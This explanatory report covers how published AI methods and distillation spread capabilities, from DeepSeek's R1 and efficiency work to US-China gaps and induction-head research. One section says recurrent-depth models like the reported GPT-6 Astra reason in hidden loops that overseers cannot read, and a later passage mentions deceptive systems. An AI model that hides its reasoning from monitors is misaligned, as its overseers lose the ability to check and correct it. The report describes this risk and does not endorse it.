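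Rivals might also have used o1's outputs. According to press reports in January 2025, researchers at OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on them. DeepSeek told the Nature referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, one of the referees, told Scientific American that he couldn't be completely sure, but that other laboratories' replications suggested DeepSeek's recipe was good enough without OpenAI's outputs. If he is right, DeepSeek gained much more from knowing that such a model was possible and which direction to pursue than from access to o1 itself.

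DeepSeek's paper showed everyone else that they needed a strong base model, but not tree search, a grader for each step or a large set of human solutions. They would have learned much of this anyway, because Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, announced Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1 and also reported matching o1 without tree search or step-by-step grading. Neither paper alone made much difference to when the basic finding became public, as with the two proofs of Parisi's conjecture. If neither company had published, outsiders might have needed several more months to work out that such a simple method was enough.

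DeepSeek's version got far more attention, partly because people could download the model. R1's release set off a fall in the US stock market, and by September 2025 users had downloaded it 10.9 million times from Hugging Face. The paper and the model together also influenced other research. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that almost all of that year's reinforcement learning research on language models might have been inspired by R1 "one way or another".

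### Replications and DAPO

Researchers began copying the recipe within days. A team led by Jiayi Pan at the University of California, Berkeley, trained a model with 3 billion parameters on Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Their project, TinyZero, reproduced the self-checking behaviour for less than $30 of computing, though on a much narrower task than AIME. Hugging Face started a larger project, Open R1, to rebuild the training code and data that DeepSeek had withheld.

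The most informative attempt came from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, working with Tsinghua University. In March 2025 they published DAPO, a modified version of GRPO. Their first run, using plain GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B, scored 30% on AIME 2024, compared with the 47% that DeepSeek had reported for the same starting model. After several changes, they reached 50% with half as many training steps as DeepSeek.

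ByteDance raised the upper limit on adjustments but not the lower one, which lets unlikely words become common more quickly and keeps the model's answers varied. It also skipped any question that the model got right every time or wrong every time, since all the advantages are then zero. ByteDance published its code and data too, so later teams could start from a working system.

The difference between 30% and 47% roughly shows how much the details missing from the January paper mattered. ByteDance fell short when it followed the published outline, even though it is a capable company with plenty of computation. But it closed the gap in about two months, so leaving out those details did not protect DeepSeek for long.

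### Meta's scaling study

OpenAI's graphs had shown that more reinforcement learning helps, but gave no way to predict by how much. Thirteen months later, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) presented a method for predicting the improvement. The researchers, working at Meta, compared ways of training reasoning models in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour). They mostly used a model with 8 billion parameters and tested it on 1,000 mathematics problems kept out of its training.

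A share of problems solved can't go above 100%, so instead of the power laws used for pretraining, Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve that levels off:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the share of problems solved after computation C, R₀ is the share solved at the start, and A is the share the method would approach with unlimited computation. C_mid is the computation needed for half the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

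Two hypothetical methods, X and Y, both start at 0.25, with B = 1. X has a ceiling of 0.61 and gets halfway there after 5,000 GPU-hours. Y has a lower ceiling of 0.52 but gets halfway there after only 2,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 20,000 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 80,000 | 0.59 | 0.51 |

A developer that compared the methods at 5,000 hours would choose Y, even though it does worse at a large budget. Khatri and colleagues found real cases like this. They also found that many popular refinements changed how fast a model improved but hardly changed its ceiling. A developer can estimate the ceiling by fitting the curve early in a run, before paying for the rest. In the longest test, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and closely predicted the result at 100,000.

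The team's own recipe, ScaleRL, had the highest ceiling, at 0.61. It combined methods that others had already published. The team began with a version of DeepSeek's GRPO and added ByteDance's uneven cap, which they said had become a widespread default. They then replaced that cap with a method from the Chinese company MiniMax that had a much higher ceiling. They also adopted a way of running generation and training side by side that the French company Mistral had used for Magistral.

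The program that writes the answers and the program that trains on them calculate slightly different probabilities, which distorts ρ in the GRPO formula. One of MiniMax's fixes was to do the last layer's calculations at higher precision, which raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A long paper can easily omit a single numerical setting like this, and a developer that didn't know about it could use a great deal of computation without making up the difference.

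Khatri and colleagues also tested ScaleRL on a larger Meta model, Llama 4 Scout, and on a mixture of mathematics and programming. Frontier models are even larger, and their developers train them on longer tasks with less clear-cut answers, so the ceilings and rankings may not hold for them. Even so, the study gave universities and smaller companies a way to compare methods using less computing power. The leading laboratories could presumably already do this with their own data.

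### Did the leading laboratories use any of it?

Researchers at Meta, Mistral and MiniMax all described large training runs based on variants of GRPO. None of these companies was clearly at the frontier in 2025, and Meta may not have used the recipe from its research study in its products.

OpenAI and Google had reasoning models before DeepSeek's R1 paper came out, so it can't have given them the basic method. OpenAI was also already scaling up reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in the computation used for it between o1 and its successor, o3, which OpenAI announced a month before R1. xAI made a similar jump between Grok 3 and Grok 4, both of which came after the paper. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet five weeks after R1, probably too soon for DeepSeek's recipe to have shaped much of its training. Any of these companies could have adopted later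 refinements, such as MiniMax's precision fix, without disclosing it.

DeepSeek did not use the recipe to take the lead either. It updated R1 in May 2025. *DeepSeek-R1's update leads all open models* reports that, by DeepSeek's own tests, the new version beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on mathematics and one programming test but trailed o3 on all of them. That November, DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeekMath-V2, which reached gold-medal standard on the problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (Willison, 2025, *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-Math-V2*). OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached that standard in July, so DeepSeek was about four months behind, roughly the same interval as between o1-preview and R1.

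## DeepSeek's efficiency methods and who gains from published research

DeepSeek's reasoning recipe started from DeepSeek-V3, a base model that cost only about $6 million to train. The company kept the cost down with several methods that got more out of each chip, some of which it had learned from other people's papers. It then published its own versions, which any developer could use, including those with far more chips than DeepSeek.

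### From Dettmers to DeepSeek

In 2021 Tim Dettmers, then at the University of Washington, published a way to train AI models on less powerful hardware. Mint reports that he never had contact with DeepSeek and learned that its team had read his work when he saw his paper among their citations.

His 2021 paper, *8-bit Optimizers via Block-wise Quantization*, is about saving memory. A training program normally keeps two running averages for every parameter, which it uses to decide how far to adjust that parameter next. For a model with a billion parameters, these averages take up 8 gigabytes at 32 bits each, but only 2 gigabytes at 8 bits each.

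8 bits can represent only 256 values. Suppose, to simplify, that the values are evenly spaced and must cover a list in which one number is 100 and all the others are below 0.3. The values will be about 0.8 apart, so the program rounds every small number to zero. Dettmers and his co-authors split the list into blocks of 2,048 numbers and gave each block its own scale. The 100 then causes this rounding only in its own block. In a block whose largest number is 0.3, the values are about 0.002 apart.

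DeepSeek applied the same principle to the main calculations of training, using much smaller blocks. This let its engineers do most of the multiplications in 8 bits instead of the usual 16.

The citation shows that DeepSeek's engineers knew Dettmers's work, but they probably didn't depend on it. Nvidia had been selling chips that could multiply 8-bit numbers since 2022, and other groups had also published ways to train with them. Without his work, DeepSeek might have spent longer on the rounding problem. Dettmers told Mint that the best part was that DeepSeek then explained in detail how it had used his ideas, so he and others could build on its version.

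### What DeepSeek published

DeepSeek's 2024 papers described two other important methods. The first, multi-head latent attention, reduces the memory a model needs to generate text. A transformer uses information about every earlier token each time it generates a new one, so it stores numbers for each. In a model with DeepSeek-V3's dimensions, ordinary attention would store 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. DeepSeek trained the model to compress these into 576 numbers and work from the compressed version.

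The second method uses sparse expert layers, a version of the mixture-of-experts design that Google had already published. Each of these layers in DeepSeek-V3 has 256 small networks, called experts, and a selector picks eight of them for each token. One more expert processes every token. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek's main addition was to divide each layer into many small experts instead of a few large ones, as in earlier designs, which allows more varied combinations.

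| Method | What it saves | Saving that DeepSeek reported |
|---|---|---|
| Latent attention | Memory while the model writes | 93% less than in DeepSeek's previous large model |
| Sparse expert layers | Computation per token | Results similar to a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with about 40% of the computation |
| 8-bit training | Time and memory in training | Up to twice the speed in theory, with a loss within 0.25% of 16-bit training |

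These savings can't simply be multiplied together, because they come from different models and affect different costs. DeepSeek-V2, which combined the first two methods, cost 42.5% less to train than the company's previous large model, a saving of a little under twofold.

Comparisons with other companies' models give larger figures. DeepSeek-V3 used 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 3.8 × 10^25, more than 11 times as many, and DeepSeek reported that V3 matched or beat it on most tests. But many researchers regard that Llama model as inefficient for its size, so the comparison overstates DeepSeek's advantage. Better training data may also account for part of the difference.

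Other Chinese companies adopted the methods quickly. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025, about seven months after the DeepSeek-V3 paper. The trillion-parameter model uses latent attention and a similar arrangement of small experts.

The leading American companies rarely disclose what they use, so their gains are harder to identify. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, concluded that American developers had found some of DeepSeek's innovations independently but that others were "genuinely new", according to Fortune (2025).

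Companies can also use published methods to build models they don't share. Thomas Sohmers, a co-founder of the chip company Positron, told Mint that DeepSeek's papers might lead to more closed models, because the papers let more companies afford to train specialized models on their own data. His company wanted such a model to help design chips and would not have to share the results.

### Recurrent depth, from public papers to GPT-6 Astra

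OpenAI's Astra, launched in September 2026, may be an example of a leader using published ideas. According to a column in Mint, it reportedly uses a method called recurrent depth. Most language models pass each token once through a fixed series of layers, but a model with recurrent depth passes it through some layers repeatedly. Running a token eight times through 10 layers takes as much calculation as running it once through 80, but the model needs the parameters of only 10 layers. The model can also do more calculation on a hard problem without writing out intermediate steps.

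Researchers had published the idea long before. *Universal Transformers* (2018), from a team that included Google researchers, proposed a transformer that applies the same layer repeatedly. Geiping and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters on 800 billion tokens. The model did better on reasoning tests when it ran more loops.

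If the report about Astra is right, a published method contributed to a model at the frontier, which would matter more than another case of a follower catching up. But the evidence is weak. The column relays someone else's report, which doesn't establish whether OpenAI took the idea from these papers or how much of Astra's improvement came from it. OpenAI's staff could have thought of looping layers themselves. The papers may have been useful mainly as a cheap early test, which a company with enough chips could then repeat in a model hundreds of times larger.

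The method also makes a model harder to supervise, because researchers can read a written chain of thought but can interpret little of the numbers passing through a loop. OpenAI reportedly limited Astra's use of recurrent depth for this reason, and the company acknowledged that its ability to monitor the model had "decreased" compared with the previous model.

### The access effect and the performance effect

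Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, provide a way to think about who gains when training becomes cheaper. They write a model's performance p as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money spent on computation. The function f_h turns money into a number of operations, which depends on the price of chips. The function f_a turns operations into performance, which depends on the quality of the methods, so a better method raises f_a.

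More efficient training has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less to reach, so more developers can afford it. For instance, training a network to recognize images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same spending buys a better model. The developers with the largest budgets benefit from this too, and because they start out ahead, they are usually the first to reach new capabilities.

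Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large company, a medium-sized one and an individual. As methods improve, the large company is the first to train a model with a new capability. After further improvements, the medium-sized company can do the same, and eventually so can the individual. By then the large company has moved on to something better.

They also describe cases where the leader's advantage shrinks. Computers have recognized handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better method barely helps the leader, while everyone else can catch up. But where only relative performance counts, as in trading shares, a leader may keep most of the profits even with a small advantage.

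The simplest version of the model assumes that every developer gets each improvement, which is nearly true when developers publish their methods but not when they keep them secret. Pilz and colleagues also expected frontier developers to find many advances first, because they can pay for large teams and the best researchers.

### How fast methods improve, and for whom

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that better methods halved the computation needed to reach a given loss about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the computation needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 each year. The estimate is based on more than 200 results from language models published between 2012 and 2023. Growth in computation still contributed more to the overall improvement in models than better methods did.

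An average like this doesn't show differences between developers. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to find the sources of the 22,000-fold gain that the earlier estimate implies for 2012 to 2023. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time and found that the innovations together accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations in the literature added less than another tenfold gain.

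Most of the missing gain depended on scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation used. By extrapolating to large models, they could account for a gain of about 6,930-fold, most of it from the switch to transformers. The gain from many other innovations hardly changed with scale.

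So Google's transformer paper was equally open to everyone but was worth far more to developers with a lot of computation. In general, a method's efficiency gain G might follow a rule such as

G(C) = 2 × (C/10^26)^0.25

where C is the number of operations the developer can afford. A developer with 10^26 operations gets a twofold gain. One with 16 times as many gets a fourfold gain, because 16^0.25 is 2.

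### Who gains, in numbers

In a hypothetical case, a leader has an effective compute of 1.6 × 10^27 operations and a follower has 10^26. These totals already account for the methods each developer uses. The table shows how the leader's advantage changes when someone publishes a new method, under different assumptions about who gains.

| Who gains from the paper | Leader | Follower | Leader's advantage | Gain at the frontier |
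|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet | 1.6 × 10^27 | 10^26 | 16 times | – |
| Both, fourfold | 6.4 × 10^27 | 4 × 10^26 | 16 times | Fourfold |
| Only the follower, fourfold, because the leader already used the method | 1.6 × 10^27 | 4 × 10^26 | 4 times | None |
| The leader fourfold and the follower twofold, because the gain grows with scale | 6.4 × 10^27 | 2 × 10^26 | 32 times | Fourfold |
| Only the leader, fourfold, because the follower invented the method | 6.4 × 10^27 | 10^26 | 64 times | Fourfold |

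When both gain fourfold, the follower gets much closer to what the leader could do before the paper, but no closer to what the leader can do now. The frontier moves as far as in any other outcome in the table, but someone who looked only at the distance between the two would conclude that the paper had made no difference. If the leader already used the method, the distance shrinks by three quarters and the frontier stays where it was, at least until the leader reacts to the competition.

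The last row comes closest to DeepSeek's position. A follower that publishes its own invention may give its strongest rivals something they lacked. In practice the effect was surely smaller, because DeepSeek's methods probably gave less than a fourfold saving and some American companies had already found part of what it published. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, thought that helping rivals mattered less than building a community around the company's software, Mint reports, since more users would suggest more improvements.

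American investors have disagreed over publication along similar lines. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, has compared making AI openly available to sharing the details of the Manhattan Project. Anjney Midha of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Mint that secrecy would make American companies less competitive by cutting them off from knowledge produced elsewhere. Khosla's concern applies to a leader that gives away a method only it has, and Midha's to one that can still learn from others. Neither man was neutral, since both had money in AI companies.

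### Copying a method or training on a model's answers

Developers behind the frontier can also learn from released models. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study of algorithmic progress, asks whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' computation can keep up. They might invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods or train on answers from the leaders' models. Ho argues that only invention could take them past the frontier, though catching up by other means might make it easier to overtake the leaders later.

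He doubts that developers with less computation invent more. They have a strong incentive to be efficient and may take risks that a leader would avoid in a very expensive training run. But they also have less computation for experiments, which account for most of AI companies' spending on computation.

Copying works surprisingly well even without a paper. In late 2020 DeepMind showed that AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of proteins accurately, but it disclosed only the outline of the design. By the time DeepMind published its full method seven months later, a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. The academics had therefore got close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy with just the result and the outline to go on. They also used only about half as much computation, which may explain some of the remaining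 difference.

Epoch AI also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's first reasoning model within about two weeks of its announcement. If the rumour is true, a leading company needed little more than the news that such a model existed to reproduce it.

A developer that copies a training method must usually train a new model, however good its information about the method. Ho assumes that this takes three months, during which the leader also improves. Leaders also learn from followers by reading their papers and hiring their researchers. Ho therefore doubts that copying can make up for having a tenth of the leader's computing power.

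The benefits of distillation are more one-sided, because the leader has no better model to imitate. In the original form of distillation, the new model learns from the probabilities that the old model assigns to all possible next tokens. Outsiders usually see only the text that the old model produces, which contains less information but is still valuable.

According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, the share of computation that American companies spend on reinforcement learning rose from a twentieth in early 2024 to more than half in 2026. A company that is behind can distil their models and get many of the successful solutions without spending computation on the failed attempts.

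### How much distillation saves

Ho tentatively estimates that distillation can let a follower use several times less computation while keeping a broad range of abilities. His evidence is mixed. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but its developers had also made other improvements. OpenAI's smaller models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini in only about 56% of comparisons. However, the smaller models do noticeably worse on questions requiring a lot of factual knowledge.

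A follower needs little data compared with pretraining. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples from R1 contained about 4 billion tokens. Anthropic says the Chinese developer MiniMax exchanged over 10 million messages with Claude. If these averaged 10,000 tokens each, as one commentator supposes, MiniMax collected about 100 billion tokens.

Anthropic's counts of exchanges with Chinese developers have grown quickly. Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the US Senate in April that Anthropic had found Chinese developers using about 24,000 accounts for 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of these and concentrated on programming, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk. In September, Anthropic reported more than 180 million messages from five Chinese companies in five months. Alibaba sent 151 million of those in three months, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs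 on American chips*.

All these figures come from Anthropic, which wants Congress to outlaw large-scale distillation and sells the product that its rivals are copying. The number of messages is also a poor measure of their value. A company might discard most of the answers, and some accounts might belong to people with other purposes. Still, even a small fraction of 151 million messages would far exceed the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to improve its smaller models.

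Distillation has limits. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 69.7% on AIME, but a 7-billion-parameter model scored only 55.5%. A developer that wants its model to reason well across many kinds of task probably also has to do its own reinforcement learning, which takes computation, practice problems and skilled engineers.

Anthropic and OpenAI can also make it harder to train on their models' outputs, by hiding the full reasoning and trying to detect bulk collection. Anthropic's early evidence suggests that its measures cut the data collected by 90% to 99%, ChinaTalk reports. At OpenAI, testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. But a company can't hide the output its customers need. A programmer, for example, has to receive the code, and can usually see which files the model edits and which tests it runs. Researchers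 have also trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary.

A released model therefore mostly helps developers behind the leader, while a published method may help the leader more if its gain grows with scale. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies kept new models private for another six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the balance between them might hardly change. That estimate is rough, but no comparable argument applies to a published method, which both sides can read.

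When one Chinese developer distils another model and then releases its own model's weights, other Chinese developers can learn from the released model and share in the gains, as the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) points out. Developers can also buy help that comes from neither published research nor released models. Companies that prepare practice problems for reinforcement learning often sell them to leading developers first and to others for less some months later, according to ChinaTalk.

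### The gap between American and Chinese models

The best-known estimate of China's distance from the frontier uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning model of July 2025 scored 145.3, slightly above the 144.0 of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had come out four months earlier. Both scores have a margin of error of two to three points, so a single comparison is less reliable than the average.

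Other estimates of the lag depend on what researchers compare. NDTV reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put the best Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind the leading closed ones on cybersecurity tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models from any country lagged by an average of four months in 2026.

The gap may have widened since. By November 2026 the United States had tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad, and American developers had made distillation harder. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests the gap could reach nine months.

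Most such estimates date models by their public release. American companies often use their strongest models privately for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so the real gap is probably larger. A ChinaTalk writer adds two months to the gap for this, based on their own judgement.

According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, estimates that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much AI computation as the leading Chinese ones, including what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with computation in the past, that advantage alone should put the American developers about 13 months ahead. The institute used evidence such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments to estimate that distillation closes about 6.5 months of that gap.

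A factor of 16 is four doublings, so over 13 months each doubling takes 3.25 months. A fourfold gain is two doublings, or 6.5 months. This agrees with 80,000 Hours, which likens the benefit of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. At the same rate, the leader in the invented example starts 13 months ahead. If only the follower gains fourfold, the lead falls to 6.5 months, and if the method works better at larger scale, the lead grows to about 16 months.

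The estimate looks convincing partly because 13 minus 6.5 is close to the seven months that Epoch AI observed. But if American companies are nine months ahead, everything that helps Chinese developers accounts for only four of the 13 months, unless the 13 is also too low. For the calculation to hold, Chinese developers' own inventions, hiring and chip-saving methods would also have to contribute almost nothing, or be offset by similar American advantages. ChinaTalk suspects that distillation is only part of what Chinese developers gain from following close behind.

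Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft gives a similar figure. He thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times. Their agreement is only modest support, since both estimates have to rely on the same scarce public evidence.

None of these figures measures the effect of published research, since a paper that helps both countries equally leaves the gap unchanged.

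### Do Chinese developers give more methods than they take?

*China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, from the America First Policy Institute, a group allied with President Trump, takes the harshest view of Chinese research. It argues that it "might be hardly an exaggeration" to call Chinese developers industrial-scale distillers instead of researchers. It points out that the best Chinese models have stayed a steady few months behind since early 2025, and argues that a repeating cycle of distillation and release fits this pattern better than independent invention, which would be less regular.

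However, Epoch AI offers another possible explanation for the steady lag, as a weak guess. The gap in capabilities may have stayed about the same because the gap in computation has. Both explanations predict a steady lag, so the lag alone isn't evidence for one over the other.

ByteDance may provide better evidence. In July 2026 its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff that the company would no longer distil other developers' models. According to Hindustan Times, he thought distillation might keep closing the gap with the leaders but would make it hard to overtake them, and he accepted that stopping was causing ByteDance to fall behind. If distillation is worth six months, ByteDance should lose ground to rivals that continue. The comparison will be imperfect because ByteDance has far more money and data than most of them.

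Chinese companies also differ in how much they distil. The blog Interconnected argues that some distil mainly because they lack data, and that large technology companies with their own popular services have less need to. Anthropic accepts that Chinese developers have the talent to compete, and says they are close to the frontier because of loopholes in export controls as well as distillation.

AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* credits Chinese developers with leading the world in efficiency research, such as latent attention, but argues that they mostly use it to imitate American products. A source told its writer that DeepSeek might have worked on self-driving cars if ChatGPT had not led Liang to bet on language models. Liang said in 2024 that unless China closed the gap between originality and imitation, it would "forever be a follower".

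The larger ideas have mostly come from the United States. Ho lists modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, which all came from OpenAI or Google. ChinaTalk agrees that China has produced some important innovations, especially in efficiency, but says American ones far outnumber them. Neither provides a count, and a fair count would be difficult because an idea like the transformer matters more than many small refinements.

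The nationality of a method can also be unclear. Chinese-born researchers make up more than a third of the top AI researchers in the United States, according to Zilan Qian of GovAI, a research organization. Of 100 such researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Their work counts as American even when they trained in China, and comparisons of papers don't capture how this migration helps the leaders.

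Which country's developers have contributed more depends on whether one counts all their discoveries or only the published ones. OpenAI and Google probably have many unpublished methods that would make the American total larger. But outsiders can't use those methods, and Chinese companies have published many of theirs, including the algorithms from DeepSeek, ByteDance and MiniMax that Meta's researchers combined in their 2025 scaling study. Since 2024, Chinese developers have probably added more to public knowledge of how to train large models than the leading American companies have. They have also learned more from American models than American companies have learned from Chinese ones.

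## Published safety research that also makes models better

DeepSeek published its efficiency methods knowing that others could use them to build better models. Safety researchers usually publish for different reasons, but some of their findings also help others build better models. RLHF is the best-known example. A smaller and clearer one is Anthropic's research on induction heads, parts of a language model that copy patterns from earlier in the text. Within a year, other researchers had used this work to design possible replacements for the transformer.

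### What an induction head does

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the parts of a trained network produce its answers. Safety researchers hope to use it to find dangerous behaviour, such as deception, that ordinary tests would miss. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), from a team at Anthropic led by Catherine Olsson, is one of the field's best-known papers.

Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, and each head weights the earlier tokens in its own way. An induction head completes repeated patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A appears again, the head makes B more likely.

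Suppose a story introduces "Marta Quill" and mentions "Marta" again a page later, with each name counting as one token. Two heads work together:

1. At "Quill", a head in an earlier layer adds the information that the previous token was "Marta".
2. At the second "Marta", the induction head gives a high weight to any token that came after "Marta", which is "Quill", and raises the probability that "Quill" comes next.

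The model can do this even if the name never appeared in its training data. Using new patterns from the input without changing the parameters is called in-context learning, and it also lets a model pick up a task from a few examples. Olsson's team argued that induction heads contribute substantially to in-context learning in general, not just word-for-word copying. The team had direct evidence for small models and mostly correlational evidence for large ones.

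Later experiments support the main claim. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers switched off the induction heads in three models and asked them to predict made-up sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and the 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues studied how the heads form in a simplified transformer. The training time needed grew with the square of the input's length, so doubling the length took about four times the training.

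### From induction heads to H3 and Hyena

Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. A state-space model instead keeps a running summary, called a state, and updates it at each token:

x_i = Ax_(i−1) + Bu_i

y_i = Cx_i + Du_i

Here u_i is the input at token i, x_i is the state and y_i is the output. The model learns A, B, C and D in training. The computation grows almost in proportion to the length of the text, but in 2022 these models were still worse than transformers at language.

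In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) looked for the reason using two simple tasks that they connected to the Anthropic research. In the induction-head task, a special symbol appears in a string of letters and again at the end, and the model must give the letter that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then sees "a" and must answer "2". The table gives each design's accuracy. S4D and gated state spaces were existing state-space designs, and H3 was the team's own.

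| Task | Guessing | S4D | Gated state spaces | H3 | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction head | 5% | 35.6% | 6.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Associative recall | 25% | 86% | 78% | 99.8% | 100% |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older designs couldn't reliably remember what came after a particular token or compare tokens in different parts of a text. They built H3 to do both:

output = Q × SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) × V)

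Q, K and V are three versions of the input, and each SSM is a state-space layer. Suppose an H3 layer is set up to remember what follows "a", and the input contains "a" followed by "2". SSM_shift holds the last few tokens, so it still has the "a" when the layer reaches the "2", and the inner multiplication lets the "2" through. SSM_diag keeps the "2" for the rest of the sequence, and multiplying by Q releases it when "a" appears again. Like an induction head, the layer links each token to the one before it and retrieves the token when that earlier one reappears.

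H3 also did better than the older designs on real text. With 125 million parameters, it had a perplexity of 21.0 on a collection of web pages, compared with at least 24.0 for the older designs and 20.6 for a transformer. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.) A hybrid of H3 with two attention layers beat the transformer, at 19.6. But a similar hybrid of gated state spaces reached 19.8, so the new design added little once a model had some attention.

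Two months later, *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli et al., 2023) extended H3 into a design that needed no attention layers. Hyena alternates multiplications with long filters that spread information across the text. When a text becomes eight times longer, growing from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens, attention needs 64 times as much computation, while Hyena needs about 10 times as much. At 335 million parameters, Hyena matched a transformer's perplexity with 20% less training computation.

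Both teams credited interpretability research. Fu and colleagues cited Olsson's team for the idea that such tasks underlie in-context learning, and Poli and colleagues described their test tasks as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability". Anthropic's research helped them more to identify the problem than to design a solution, because H3's multiplications came from an earlier method called linear attention.

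The architecture researchers might have reached the same diagnosis without Anthropic's paper. According to *Zoology* (2023), researchers were building networks for associative recall by 1969, and by 2014 they were testing modern networks on artificial versions of the task. But the older state-space designs scored 78% and 86% on recall, which looks like a minor weakness. Their failure on the induction-head task was much more obvious. Anthropic's paper probably saved the architecture researchers some searching, but not years of it.

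There is little sign that frontier models benefited from this work. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey, credits H3 as the first design to close most of the gap between state-space layers and attention. It also traces the fast software used by later state-space models to H3. The best known of these models is Mamba (2023), which Tri Dao of the H3 team co-developed. AI21 Labs combined Mamba layers with attention in its open-weight model Jamba. But the largest H3 hybrid had 2.7 billion parameters, about a sixty-fifth of GPT-3's size, and nothing public shows that a frontier model used H3 or Hyena. A leading developer could have privately adopted a later design based on one of them, for instance to process long documents with less compute.

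### How openness could improve safety

The first argument for publishing safety research is that outsiders can check it. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that continuous outside auditing is the only reliable way to find hidden failures in systems that may behave deceptively. However, his pilot study suggests that outsiders seldom check. None of the ten safety papers he examined cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. The sample is tiny and he coded it alone, but the top of his margin of error is still only 28% of such papers.

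Publication also lets other developers adopt safeguards. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said in an interview that the company plans to share its safety work because it wants to help people build safe models. This works best for safeguards that put a developer at little disadvantage. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, which a developer in a close race could not use without falling behind, even if the method were public. Rivals are more likely to adopt a safety method that also improves their product, as they did with RLHF. The safety research that spreads most easily may therefore also speed up the field.

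Academics need published methods to study the systems companies are building now. They also need publications for their careers, so a field that works in secret will struggle to recruit them. A mathematician at the University of Melbourne argued in a 2023 forum debate that his colleagues would publish something anyway, and that he would prefer it to be safety research.

Governments also have an interest in knowing what is coming. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) note that openness gives outsiders some view of the projects inside laboratories, which they need to hold those laboratories accountable. This is a better argument for disclosing capabilities, risks and the pace of progress than for disclosing methods, because officials can prepare for a more capable model without knowing how to train one.

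### Bostrom on speed and competition

Bostrom thinks openness about safety techniques and goals is probably good, but openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could make the race to advanced AI more competitive. Research on induction heads fits both categories, because it was safety work that also produced a scientific finding about why transformers work well.

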